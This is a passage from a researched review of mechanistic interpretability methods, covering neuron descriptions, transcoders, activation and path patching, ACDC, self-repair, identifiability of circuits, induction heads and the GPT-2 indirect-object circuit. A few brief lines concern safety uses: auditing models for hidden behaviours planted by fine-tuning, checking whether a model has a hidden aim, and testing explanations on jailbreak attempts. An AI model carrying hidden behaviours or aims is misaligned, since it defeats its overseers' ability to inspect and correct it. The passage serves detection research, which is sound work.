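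Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization. A neuron starts by detecting one pattern, then begins responding to related patterns, and may go on to respond to patterns related to those. One neuron detected the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and ended up responding to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

The trouble with this idea is that one can connect almost any two things in enough steps. People are good at finding themes in arbitrary groups of examples, as the annotators who studied BERT showed. But if recursive generalization is right, a neuron should take on new jobs one at a time during training, each close to a job it already has. If a network packed things together only because they rarely occur at the same time, there would be no reason for these intermediate steps. Cammarata has watched neurons develop during training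 and says this pattern has held in every case he has seen, which is much better support for the idea than a story about the finished neuron would be.

Still, a neuron can have more than one meaning even when there is a sensible explanation for how it developed. Someone who sees only that the "iy" neuron is active can't tell whether the text contains those letters or is about putting up a shelf, even if they know how the neuron came to respond to both.

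The companion paper by Tigges and colleagues relies less on whether a set of examples looks coherent. For each neuron, the researchers traced which earlier neurons activate it and which later ones use its output, and sorted its strong activations into "modes" by these connections. One neuron has a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes. Most of the neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect, though Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

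### Testing the descriptions

In the same study, AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote a description of each in plain language. A judge model then used the descriptions to decide whether a neuron would be active in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random text.

That test is easier than it sounds, because most random passages have nothing to do with Colorado. A vague description such as "places in the western United States" might do nearly as well as a precise one. A judge with high accuracy can also raise many false alarms. Suppose a neuron is strongly active in one passage in 1,000, and the judge correctly labels 95% of the passages where it is active and 95% of those where it isn't. Out of 100,000 passages, the judge would correctly pick out 95 and wrongly pick out 4,995, so fewer than one in 50 of its positive answers would be right.

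The simulation test is harder. The researchers removed a neuron's activations, which made the model's predictions worse, and then put in values that the judge had guessed token by token from the description. For strong activations, the guesses repaired 73% of the repairable damage. To do well on this test, a description has to convey roughly when and how strongly the neuron activates, and errors count more when they affect the model more. This seems to be the best evidence so far that short descriptions of neurons in a large language model can be accurate enough to use.

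In a third test, a model used the descriptions to write new text, which activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This shows that the descriptions identify something the neurons respond to, but it doesn't rule out that the neurons respond to other things too.

All of this mainly concerns strong activations. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their effect when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, and argue that these activations are the ones worth explaining. Shabalin and Piotrowski similarly found that neurons in Gemma 3 were about as interpretable as transcoder features when judged by the strongest activations, but did noticeably worse when judged by examples from the whole range. This difference may explain much of the conflict with *Towards Monosemanticity*, where the rater looked at examples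 from the whole range.

A high score for a neuron's description doesn't prove that the neuron has one meaning. *DUNE* (2026) examines three neurons in the smallest Gemma 3 model. One responds to web styling and conversational prose, another to passages about chemistry, biology and software, and the third to mathematical notation and everyday prose. The third had the highest automated score of the three, 0.93.

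The choice of test texts also matters. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, points out that safety researchers most need explanations that hold in unfamiliar situations. The post suggests testing on nonsense, attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules, and prompts with new patterns that the model has to learn as it reads. A description that works on ordinary web pages might fail on all of these. The post also proposes that, at a minimum, an explanation should tell people more about what the model will do than they could learn by reading the prompt.

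No outside group has yet confirmed the 90% figure. inneratom-ai's published study counts neurons without labelling them, and a labelling study is to follow.

### What a neuron adds

Most descriptions of neurons cover what activates them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) instead examines what neurons contribute to the output. The work came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which has a financial interest in Goodfire but had spent years developing the rival approach.

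To read a neuron's contribution, they use the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, a tool from Anthropic for identifying the concepts that a model represents partway through its computation. It measures how small changes to the vector at one layer affect what the model computes later, and averages this over many positions in a large amount of text to get one matrix per layer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) explain in *Circuits Updates* that some positions are very noisy and can spoil the average, a problem that a newer version of the lens tries to correct.

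One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B has a single effect on the model's output, which is to add the name "John". It does this both when the text is about the author of the fourth Gospel and when it is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. Judged only by the inputs that activate it, the neuron looks like a textbook case of polysemanticity, and the automated description of those inputs doesn't mention "John".

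Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled. A neuron always adds the same vector, changing only its size and sign, so it cannot add "John" in one context and "Colorado" in another unless that vector contains both. The result suggests that such vectors are rare. They also found that a neuron's output means roughly the same thing across most layers, so a reader doesn't need a new dictionary for each layer.

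But this only helps describe what a neuron does once it is active. Predicting when the neuron that adds "John" will be active still requires an account of its inputs, which are the difficult part for this neuron. Facts are not neatly stored in single neurons either. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although most of those neurons represented something related to the fact.

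In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), the same researchers tried neurons on practical tasks. Neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Autoencoder features also fell short of such classifiers in Google's test. Neurons were about as good as trained methods at steering a model's behaviour. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that fine-tuning had introduced, a task where they have the advantage that the same neuron can be compared before and after fine-tuning.

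### Neurons inside transcoders

If neurons were the wrong units, a transcoder trained to imitate an MLP block should learn features quite different from neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski checked 13 published transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. They looked for features whose input and output directions both closely matched those of a single neuron, and called these neuron features.

Neuron features made up a minority of each dictionary but were active far more often than the others. In the later layers of the Gemma 3 models, they accounted for 58% of all feature activations in the smallest model studied and 83% in the largest. Each was typically active about a third as often as the neuron it matched, so the transcoder seems to have learned a version of that neuron without its weaker activations.

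Neuron features are also more stable than the rest of the dictionary. In a transcoder with about 32,000 features, about 7,600 of the 8,100 or so neuron features reappeared when the researchers retrained it from a different random seed. Only about 2,200 of the remaining 24,000 or so did. Doubts about whether dictionaries describe anything fixed in a model therefore apply mostly to features that are not neurons.

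The findings are less favourable to neurons in early layers, where neuron features are rare, possibly because the neurons there are more polysemantic. Transcoders are also much better than neurons at detecting very specific patterns. When Shabalin and Piotrowski searched for units that detect particular two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature was most active on the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, and the best neuron in almost none. For neurons in a newer mixture-of-experts model, Gemma 4 26B A4B, the figure was 20.1%, so having more neurons may help.

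When the researchers kept only the strongest neuron activations, the model predicted poorly until they trained an extra matrix to correct each block's output. With that correction, the remaining neurons preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did, but reproduced each block's output less accurately. Some of what transcoders reproduce evidently has little effect on the model's predictions.

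Superposition could still exist outside the neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that models compress features in the residual stream, where dimensions are scarce, but not in the neurons, where interference would cause too much noise. This seems plausible because the stream has far fewer dimensions than the model has neurons. If Linsefors is right, researchers could read neurons directly but would still need autoencoders or something similar to interpret the stream.

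### From neurons to the network

MIT Technology Review covered the essay in October 2026 under the headline "We were looking at it wrong", and found several skeptics. According to a summary of the article in *Media Monitor* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems any easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that the essay gives outsiders an unrealistic view of the field, and estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings.

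None of them is hostile to interpretability. Potts had defended the field a year earlier in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), so his complaint is about this argument in particular. Nanda's team had already announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had given up on complete reverse engineering as its main goal, and that decision would be hard to change.

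"Little more than a hunch" seems too harsh now that Tigges and colleagues have published their tests, and Arora and colleagues had independent results months before the essay appeared. The phrase is fairer as a comment on the 90% estimate.

Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% measure different things, so they could both be right. Cammarata counts neuron poles with one main job. Hilton is referring to everything that goes on inside a model. There is no agreed unit for that, so his figure is best read as a rough way of saying that nearly all of it remains unexplained. A list of neurons and their jobs leaves out the attention heads, which have about a third of the weights in a model built like GPT-3. It also leaves out how the neurons work together, and a model with a million neurons has an enormous number of possible connections between them.

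Networks that do only modular addition are a useful comparison. Nanda and colleagues had a simple formula for most of the neurons in their network, but only later work by Yip and colleagues explained what such neurons compute together.

Cammarata concedes some of this. He told MIT Technology Review that some people had taken his claims too far, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question. The retrained InceptionV1 is the only non-trivial network he names as one he feels he mostly understands. His earlier work met a stricter standard of understanding than that feeling, because he and his colleagues could replace InceptionV1's curve detectors with neurons whose weights they had set by hand.

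## Testing a mechanism by intervening on it

A probe may find information that the network never uses, as with the coastlines. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) give the example of a network that takes a number x, computes three hidden units, h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. A probe could read x from h₁ perfectly, but h₁ has no connection to the output. Someone who only watched the activations could not tell h₁ from h₃, because they are always equal. But setting h₁ to zero leaves the output at x, while setting h₃ to zero makes the output zero.

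### Removing a component

The hard part of ablation is deciding what to replace a component's output with. Suppose an attention head outputs 9, 10 or 11 depending on a name in the prompt, and later layers work properly only if the output is near 10. Zero ablation sets the output to 0, which removes the information about the name but also disrupts the later layers. Mean ablation sets it to 10, the average over some reference set of prompts, which removes only the variation. Resample ablation uses the head's output on another prompt, perhaps 11 instead of 9, so the later layers always get a value that the head actually produces. A single replacement can give an unrepresentative result, so researchers average over several.

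Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They found zero ablation noisy and used mean ablation instead. They took the average over sentences with three different names, because sentences of the original kind all repeat one name, and averaging over them would have preserved the repetition that the model uses to find the answer.

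### Copying an activation from another run

Activation patching, the method behind the experiment with the capitals of France and Italy, runs the model three times. In the clean run, the prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher saves the activations. In the corrupted run, the prompt is "The Colosseum is in". The patched run uses the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher replaces one component's activation with the value saved from the clean run. If the model now answers "Paris", that component carries information that affects the answer.

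A common measure is the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". Say this difference is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 2.5 in the patched run. The restoration score is then:

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2.5 − (−2)) / (4 − (−2)) = 4.5 / 6 = 0.75

A score of 0 means the patch restored none of the difference, and 1 means it restored all of it. Scores can fall outside this range, and the scores of different components need not add up to 1. Barez and colleagues warn that the score becomes erratic when the clean and corrupted runs barely differ, because the denominator is close to zero.

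Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend measuring the logit difference rather than the probability of the right answer. A head that raises the logits of all cities equally doesn't change the difference, which is appropriate when studying how the model picks the city. Probability can also hide components that work against the right answer, because it can't fall below zero. In one of their experiments, the corrupted prompt had already reduced the right answer's probability to 0.03, so these components could barely lower it further. The logit difference revealed two such heads in GPT-2 Small, but the probability revealed only one of them.

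Researchers can also copy activations from the corrupted run into the clean one, and the results may seem to contradict those from patching in the other direction. Suppose that either of two heads is enough to produce "Paris". Copying one head's clean activation into the corrupted run restores the answer, but copying its corrupted activation into the clean run changes nothing, because the other head still produces "Paris". If the model needs both heads, copying one clean activation doesn't restore the answer, but copying one corrupted activation removes it. Patching into the corrupted run tests whether a component is sufficient for the answer, while patching into the clean run tests whether it is necessary.

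### Following the connections

Patching a component shows its total effect but not which connections carry it. Suppose head A adds 1 to a logit directly, and head B uses A's output to add another 2. Removing A's output lowers the logit by 3. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching, which replaces A's output only along chosen connections. Patching the direct connection to the logits lowers the logit by 1, and patching the connection to B lowers it by 2. A researcher can start at the logits, find the heads that affect them directly, then look for the heads that affect those, and so on back to the input.

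This takes a great many runs, since GPT-2 Small has about 32,000 connections even if one counts only those between heads, MLP blocks and similar parts. A cheaper method estimates the effect of each patch from the gradient, meaning how fast the score changes as an activation changes:

effect ≈ gradient × (clean activation − corrupted activation)

According to Barez and colleagues, two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for every connection at once. But the estimate treats the model as linear. Suppose the score is ReLU(h − 1), and the activation h is 3 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. The true effect is 2. The gradient is 1 at h = 3, giving an estimate of 3, and 0 at h = 0, giving an estimate of 0. Integrated gradients, the slower method, uses the average gradient between those points, 2/3, and gives the correct effect of 2.

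Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery):

1. Start with all the model's connections, choose a threshold τ, and sort the components from the output back to the input.
2. Take the next component and pick a connection that leads into it. Replace what the connection carries with its value on a corrupted prompt.
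3. Measure how far the predictions now are from the full model's, using the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions match. If the divergence rose by less than τ, delete the connection permanently. Otherwise put it back.
4. Repeat this for every connection into the component, then move on to the next component until none are left.

The connections that ACDC keeps form the proposed circuit. On prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", where the model should continue with a number above 17, ACDC kept 68 of the model's 32,000 connections, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand.

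ACDC is less dependable than this suggests. If either of two heads is enough for the task, it deletes whichever it tests first and keeps the other. Conmy and colleagues found that the order of testing affected one of their results. They also tried ACDC on two small transformers that they had compiled from known programs, so they knew the right circuits. ACDC did badly when it replaced activations with those from corrupted prompts and perfectly when it replaced them with zeros, although zeros had worked poorly for Wang and colleagues in GPT-2.

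### Starting from the algorithm

Causal abstraction is a framework for testing whether a network runs a candidate algorithm. The researcher changes a variable in the algorithm, makes the matching change in the network, and checks whether the two still give the same output.

For example, suppose a network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that it adds the first two and then adds the third. With inputs 1, 2 and 3, the intermediate sum is 3. With inputs 4, 5 and 9, it is 9. The researcher runs the network on 1, 2 and 3, but replaces the activations thought to hold the intermediate sum with those from the 4, 5, 9 run. The hypothesis predicts an output of 9 + 3 = 12. If those activations instead held the sum of the last two numbers, the output would be 1 + 14 = 15.

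Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree. Since a network may spread a variable over many neurons, distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to learn which directions in activation space to swap. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) say in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that perfect accuracy is uncommon in practice, but that a higher score justifies more confidence in using the algorithm as a stand-in for the network.

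### Faithful, complete and minimal

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for a circuit. A circuit is faithful if it does the task as well as the full model after everything else in the model is ablated. It is complete if it contains everything the model uses for the task, and minimal if it contains nothing irrelevant.

Completeness is the hardest to check. If F is the score on the task, C the circuit and M the full model, then

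|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small for every set K of the circuit's parts. In other words, damaging the circuit and the model in the same way should have the same effect on both. For minimality, each part of the circuit has to make a difference to the score at least when some set of other parts is missing.

A made-up model with three components shows how these differ. Component A contributes 3 to the output. B contributes 0 while A is working, but 3 if A is missing. D has nothing to do with the task. The full model outputs 3.

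| Proposed circuit | Output on its own | Faithful | Complete | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | yes | no | yes |
| B | 3 | yes | no | yes |
| A and B | 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| A, B and D | 3 | yes | yes | no |

The circuit with only A fails on completeness because removing A reduces its output to 0, while the full model still outputs 3 without A. The circuit with only B is the troubling one because it reproduces the model's answer perfectly, even though B contributes nothing in the intact model. A researcher who ablated A and B one at a time in the full model would see no change either time and might conclude that neither matters.

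Researchers can't run the full completeness test on a large circuit. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so they test only some of them. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes the usual shortcut of ablating random parts of the circuit and comparing it with the full model.

Faithfulness scores can be hard to interpret. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) points out that a score means little without a reference point, so it compares each circuit's score with a distribution of reference scores. *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (2024) argues that common measurements have moved away from the original question of whether the circuit can do the task by itself. Circuits from earlier patching methods did poorly by that standard.

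*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) compares a circuit of 189 heads with a random set of heads. The circuit alone did the task better than the intact model, while the random set did far worse. This is strong evidence that these particular heads matter for the task. But a circuit that outperforms the model doesn't match its behavior, and it may do better just because it leaves out heads that make the correct answer less likely. The circuit is also less minimal because it has so many heads.

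### When other components compensate

Component B's behaviour is plausible. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter language model on 1,209 prompts about facts. It measured how much each layer directly added to the logit of the model's preferred answer, and how much that logit fell when the layer was ablated. For most layers and prompts, the fall was smaller than the direct contribution. One would expect it to be at least as large, since ablation also deprives later layers of something they might use.

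The reason was that later layers changed their outputs in response to the ablation. In some examples, ablating one attention layer made a later one contribute much more. Some late MLP blocks normally lower the leading answer's logit, and they lowered it less once it had already fallen. In the middle layers, these changes together made up for about 70% of the drop in the logit. Ablating a layer that directly added 2 to the logit could therefore lower it by only 0.6.

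Wang and colleagues had noticed backup heads in GPT-2 and suspected that dropout caused them. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, which would make spares useful. But McGrath and colleagues found backup behavior in a model trained without dropout, so there must be another cause. They conjecture that training itself might occasionally break components.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same thing with single heads, on general text and in several families of models. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair made up the other 0.3. The amount varied widely from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

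Perhaps 30% of this repair comes from the step that rescales the final vector to a standard size, rather than from another component taking over. Removing a head usually makes the vector shorter, so the rescaling enlarges what is left. Rushing and Nanda looked at a head in the last layer of a small model, where only this rescaling could compensate. When they zero-ablated the head, the right token's logit sometimes went up, even though the head had been helping to raise it. A small effect from an ablation is therefore weak evidence that a component is unimportant, so it makes sense to measure the component's direct contribution as well.

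### When the corrupted prompt changes the answer

Zhang and Nanda compared two common ways of corrupting a prompt: adding random noise to the embeddings of the key words, and swapping those words for similar ones, such as "Colosseum" for "Eiffel Tower". Earlier work with noise had suggested that GPT-2 XL recalls facts mainly in its early-middle MLP blocks. Zhang and Nanda also found a clear peak near layer 16 with noise, but it almost disappeared when they swapped words. The peak was two to five times higher with noise.

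The two methods also gave different results for which heads matter in the Mary-and-John sentences, probably because noise puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use. On clean prompts, the heads that copy the answer give 0.58 of their attention to the right name. After a swap, they attend just as strongly to the other name. After noise, they give 0.26 to one name and 0.21 to the other. Restoring the heads that normally direct this attention fully recovered the score after a swap (1.04) but only about half of it after noise (0.49). This is a good reason to prefer swaps, as Zhang and Nanda do.

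The result also depends on which words the researcher swaps. Changing the second "John" mostly failed to detect the three heads that copy the name, but changing the two names in the opening clause detected all three with almost every technique. Neither result seems wrong, because patching finds the components that carry whatever differs between the two prompts. Readers therefore need to know the corrupted prompt to interpret a list of important heads.

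### When a patch opens an unused pathway

The most disputed problem arises when researchers patch a direction in activation space instead of a whole component. In the tiny network at the start of this section, h₁ holds x but has no connection to the output, while h₂ is connected but always zero, so neither normally affects the output. Suppose x is 1 and a researcher patches in the value from a run with x = 5, but only along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂. The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

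The patch uses the difference in h₁ to switch on h₂, a pathway that is dormant on every real input. The network then behaves exactly as if the patch had replaced x, which wrongly suggests that the network stores x in that direction.

Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in an MLP block of GPT-2 Small. If the block mattered, patching all of it should have reduced the model's preference for the right name, but the preference rose by 8%. Patching a single direction that DAS had found in the block reduced the preference by 46.7%. The block's 3,072 neurons feed into only 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of its dimensions cannot affect anything later in the model. When the researchers removed the part of the direction that lay in those dimensions, the effect fell to 13.5%. They ran the same check on a direction in the residual stream and accepted it as genuine because its effect fell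 only from 140.7% to 127.5%.

Wu and colleagues object to calling any of this an illusion. They apply the check to h₃, the unit that plainly carries x in the tiny network. Patching h₃ from the run with x = 5 gives the right output, 5. But after they remove the part of its direction that can't affect the output, the same patch gives only 1.8. h₃ therefore fails the check, even though it is the one direction that everyone agrees is real. They also note that the direction in GPT-2 flipped the model's answer at most 4.2% of the time, which they read as a failure to find anything.

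The h₃ example shows that the check is unreliable on its own, but it doesn't explain how part of a block could have a large effect when the whole block had none. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) offers a general explanation by proving that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of the whole. If the whole state moves the output by 3 and a learned part moves it by 5, the rest must move it by −2. The learned part has the larger effect because the method left out whatever pushes the other way, so the larger number isn't evidence that the part represents the concept more cleanly.

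Standard DAS training rewards a larger effect, so it tends to find such parts. In a small Qwen model, one learned direction at the last state before the output moved the answer about three times as far as replacing the entire input did. Across fourteen models, Tanyel and Ayvaz removed most of this excess by changing only the training objective, from the largest possible effect to the effect of the real input. Reports of a learned direction's effect should therefore also include the effect of patching the whole state. A big effect doesn't show that the model uses the direction, though Wu and colleagues may still be right that such directions are useful for controlling a model.

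### How many explanations fit

Even if an explanation passes a test perfectly, another explanation might have passed too. Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data can determine a single set of parameters. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether mechanistic explanations are identifiable too, using networks small enough that they could list the candidate explanations.

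Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes "exclusive or". They ran every possible circuit as a separate network and found 85 that made no mistakes. They then tried to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, such as AND and OR, and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in all. They also started from just two algorithms for "exclusive or" and searched the network for places where it might run them. Both algorithms fitted with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, and they could be mapped onto the neurons in 159 ways.

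As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, up to about four gates, probably because the network had less spare capacity. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

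These counts are less worrying than they look, because the tests were weak. "Exclusive or" has only four inputs, with a little noise added, and many mechanisms can reproduce it. The tests also required circuits to be faithful but didn't require them to be complete. In the three-component example above, A alone and B alone are both perfectly faithful circuits, but the completeness test rejects both. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for the parts it leaves out. They are more doubtful about choosing the smallest circuit, and in their experiments simplicity did not narrow the choice to one.

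Another reply is that uniqueness doesn't matter. If two explanations both predict what the model will do and how it will respond to changes, an engineer can use either. Physics has long had two formulations of classical mechanics that make the same predictions. This position is sensible for someone who wants to steer a model, but it suits a safety researcher less well. Finding out whether a model has a hidden aim requires knowing which explanation is true, and rival explanations may make different predictions on inputs that nobody has tested. The coset account of permutation networks shows that a wrong explanation can pass sensible tests.

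Later work suggests that the problem is not confined to toy networks. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) finds it in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, but reassuringly, the circuits implemented the same function despite their different structures. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), by contrast, reports that its differing circuits were not interchangeable. The two could both be right, because the first varied the prompts and the second varied the analyst's choices, such as how to run the search. If so, finding a second circuit is more worrying after a change in the analyst's choices than after a change in the prompts.

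*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of each group of neurons that seemed to explain a language model's answers. Alternative subsets were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. This is mildly encouraging, though the test covered only alternatives within the groups the researchers had already picked.

### Five things to measure

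In November 2026, Barez and colleagues proposed that researchers evaluate every mechanistic claim on five dimensions. They complained that existing papers use incompatible measures, often test hand-picked examples, and leave out simple baselines.

| Dimension | What it covers | Example of a measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Whether importance scores match the effects of real interventions | Correlation between the two |
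| Completeness | How much of the behaviour the chosen parts account for | Share of prompts on which intervening on them has a real effect |
| Stability | Whether the finding survives changes that shouldn't matter | Agreement across random seeds and paraphrases |
| Causal validity | Whether the parts are necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour | Ablating the parts, then ablating everything else |
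| Human interpretability | Whether the explanation helps people | How much better people predict the model when they have it |

"Completeness" has a looser meaning here than it did for Wang and colleagues, who wanted the circuit and the model to respond alike to every kind of damage. Causal validity includes part of that requirement. It measures necessity as the share of performance lost when the circuit's parts are removed, and sufficiency as the share that remains when only those parts are left. In the three-component example, A scores 0 for necessity and 1 for sufficiency, while A and B together score 1 for both. Barez and colleagues say that a circuit is rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient at the same time, and that it typically explains 60% to 80% of the variation in behaviour.

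They also recommend comparing each result with random sets of components of the same size, and publishing the scores on all five dimensions, not only the good ones. All of this would be expensive, especially the studies with human subjects, and they admit that any threshold for success is somewhat arbitrary. None of the five dimensions directly tests whether a rival explanation would score just as well. Stability comes closest, but a search that always tests connections in the same order could return the same circuit every time and miss a different one that is equally good.

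## Circuits found in image and language models

A circuit is a part of a network that carries out an identifiable task. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka treat a network as a directed graph G = (V, E), with neurons as its nodes V and weighted connections as its edges E, and define a circuit as a subgraph C = (V_C, E_C), where V_C ⊆ V and E_C ⊆ E. Researchers differ on what the nodes should be. Olah and colleagues used features in 2020, while much of the later work uses whole attention heads, which gives smaller graphs but coarser explanations.

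A circuit includes the connections between important parts, called edges, as well as the parts themselves. Suppose that removing either of two attention heads ruins a model's answer. The first head might find a name and pass its position to the second, which copies the name to the output. Or the heads might work separately, each supplying half of what the output needs. The list of important heads is the same in both cases, but replacing what the second head receives from the first changes the second head's behavior only if the heads work in sequence.

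### Curve detectors in InceptionV1

The curve detectors that Olah and colleagues studied, in an early layer of InceptionV1, respond to curved lines with a radius of about 60 pixels. Their main inputs are line detectors and simpler curve detectors in earlier layers. A 5 × 5 grid of weights connects each simpler curve detector to each later one, with one weight for each relative position. When both detectors are tuned to the same angle, the large positive weights in the grid form a curve. The later detector therefore responds to short pieces of curve positioned along a longer one. Neurons in the next layer use the curve detectors' output to detect circles, spirals and three-dimensional shapes.

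Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, tested this account with the hand-set substitute described earlier. A small program set the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers, using the algorithm that the researchers had read from the original. The artificial neurons matched the natural ones on synthetic curves with a range of radii and angles, but were less robust to colours and textures. The account therefore covers the main algorithm but not everything the natural neurons do. Nobody understood the role of many small weights, and Olah and colleagues could not rule out that something else occasionally activates the detectors.

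The curve-detection circuit is still one of the best-supported circuits, but curves are an easy case. People already know what a curve is and can see one in a grid of weights, whereas the weights of an attention head don't form a recognizable picture.

### Induction heads

The best-known circuit in language models consists of two attention heads in different layers, which together continue a repeated pattern. For example, if the text so far is A B C A, where each letter stands for any token, the circuit predicts B as the next token.

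The first head, called a previous-token head, attends from every position to the one before it and copies that token's identity forward.

| Position | Token | What the first head adds there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | nothing useful, as no token comes before |
| 2 | B | the previous token was A |
| 3 | C | the previous token was B |
| 4 | A | the previous token was C |

The second head, called the induction head, forms its query at position 4 from the current token, A, and compares it with keys formed from what the first head added. Only position 2 matches, so the induction head attends there, copies the token at that position, B, and raises B's logit. It has to be in a later layer because it uses the first head's output, so one-layer models don't have this circuit. The circuit works even for two tokens that never appeared together in training, because it doesn't rely on a stored list of pairs.

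Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, hypothesized that induction heads do much more than copy, and that they account for most in-context learning in models of any size, partly by matching tokens that are similar but not identical. In-context learning means getting better at prediction by using earlier parts of the same text. They measured it as the loss on the 500th token minus the loss on the 50th, so losses of 2.6 and 3.0 would give a score of −0.4.

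"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" (2022) followed 34 transformers through training and ablated attention heads more than 50,000 times. In models with more than one layer, most of the ability to learn in context appeared during a short period early in training, the same period in which induction heads formed. When the researchers changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the ability appeared at that time too. In small models, ablating the induction heads greatly reduced in-context learning.

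For large models the evidence was only correlational, so something else that develops at the same time could be responsible. Olsson and colleagues also found the weights of large models too complicated to analyse in this way, so they identified induction heads by behaviour. They counted a head as an induction head if, on repeated sequences of random tokens, it attended to the token that had followed the current token's previous occurrence and raised that token's logit. This test finds heads that act like induction heads but doesn't show that they work by the same two steps.

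More recent experiments provide some of the missing causal evidence. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports ablating every induction head in models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. On artificial sequences that the models had to learn from the prompt, the two smaller models fell to chance. The largest also did much worse than before, but stayed above chance. Ablating the same number of other heads made little difference. Induction heads are clearly important for this task, but one would expect them to be, so the result is weaker evidence that they matter for in-context learning on ordinary text.

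### Indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small

Wang and colleagues, most of whom worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety group, wanted to fully explain how a real language model does one task in English. Their test sentences followed the pattern of "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is the indirect object, "Mary". A model can get this answer by listing the names, removing any that appears twice, and outputting the one that is left.

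The circuit that they found with path patching has 26 heads, which they sorted into seven classes.

| Class | Heads | Job in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Mark the word after the first "John" |
| Duplicate-token heads and induction heads | 7 in total | At the second "John", signal that the name is a repeat and where it first appeared |
| S-inhibition heads (S for "subject") | 4 | Carry this signal to the last word and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
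| Name movers | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Take over the copying if the name movers are missing |

The table shows how the parts interact, which a ranking of heads by importance would not. For example, the S-inhibition heads affect the answer by changing the name movers' queries. They seem to pass on the position of "John" more than the name itself, much as a computer program can pass the address of a piece of data instead of the data. Patching the S-inhibition heads reduced the logit difference, and altering the position information from the duplicate-token and induction heads produced at least 88% of that reduction. Changing the repeated name but keeping its position produced less than 8%.

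In the full model, the logit for the right name was on average 3.56 higher than for the wrong one. The circuit alone gave a difference of 3.10, 87% of the full model's. A simpler version with half as many heads, without the backups and negative name movers, came within 0.1 of the full model's difference. It scored better on faithfulness because it left out heads that lower the right name's logit, although those heads are part of what the model does.

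The circuit did worse on completeness. Removing random sets of heads, or whole classes of them, affected the circuit and the model similarly. But when the researchers searched for the most damaging sets, they found one whose removal left the two 3.09 apart, almost as much as the model's entire preference for the right name. These sets usually mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious meaning, so the circuit must be missing something that matters when parts of it are removed.

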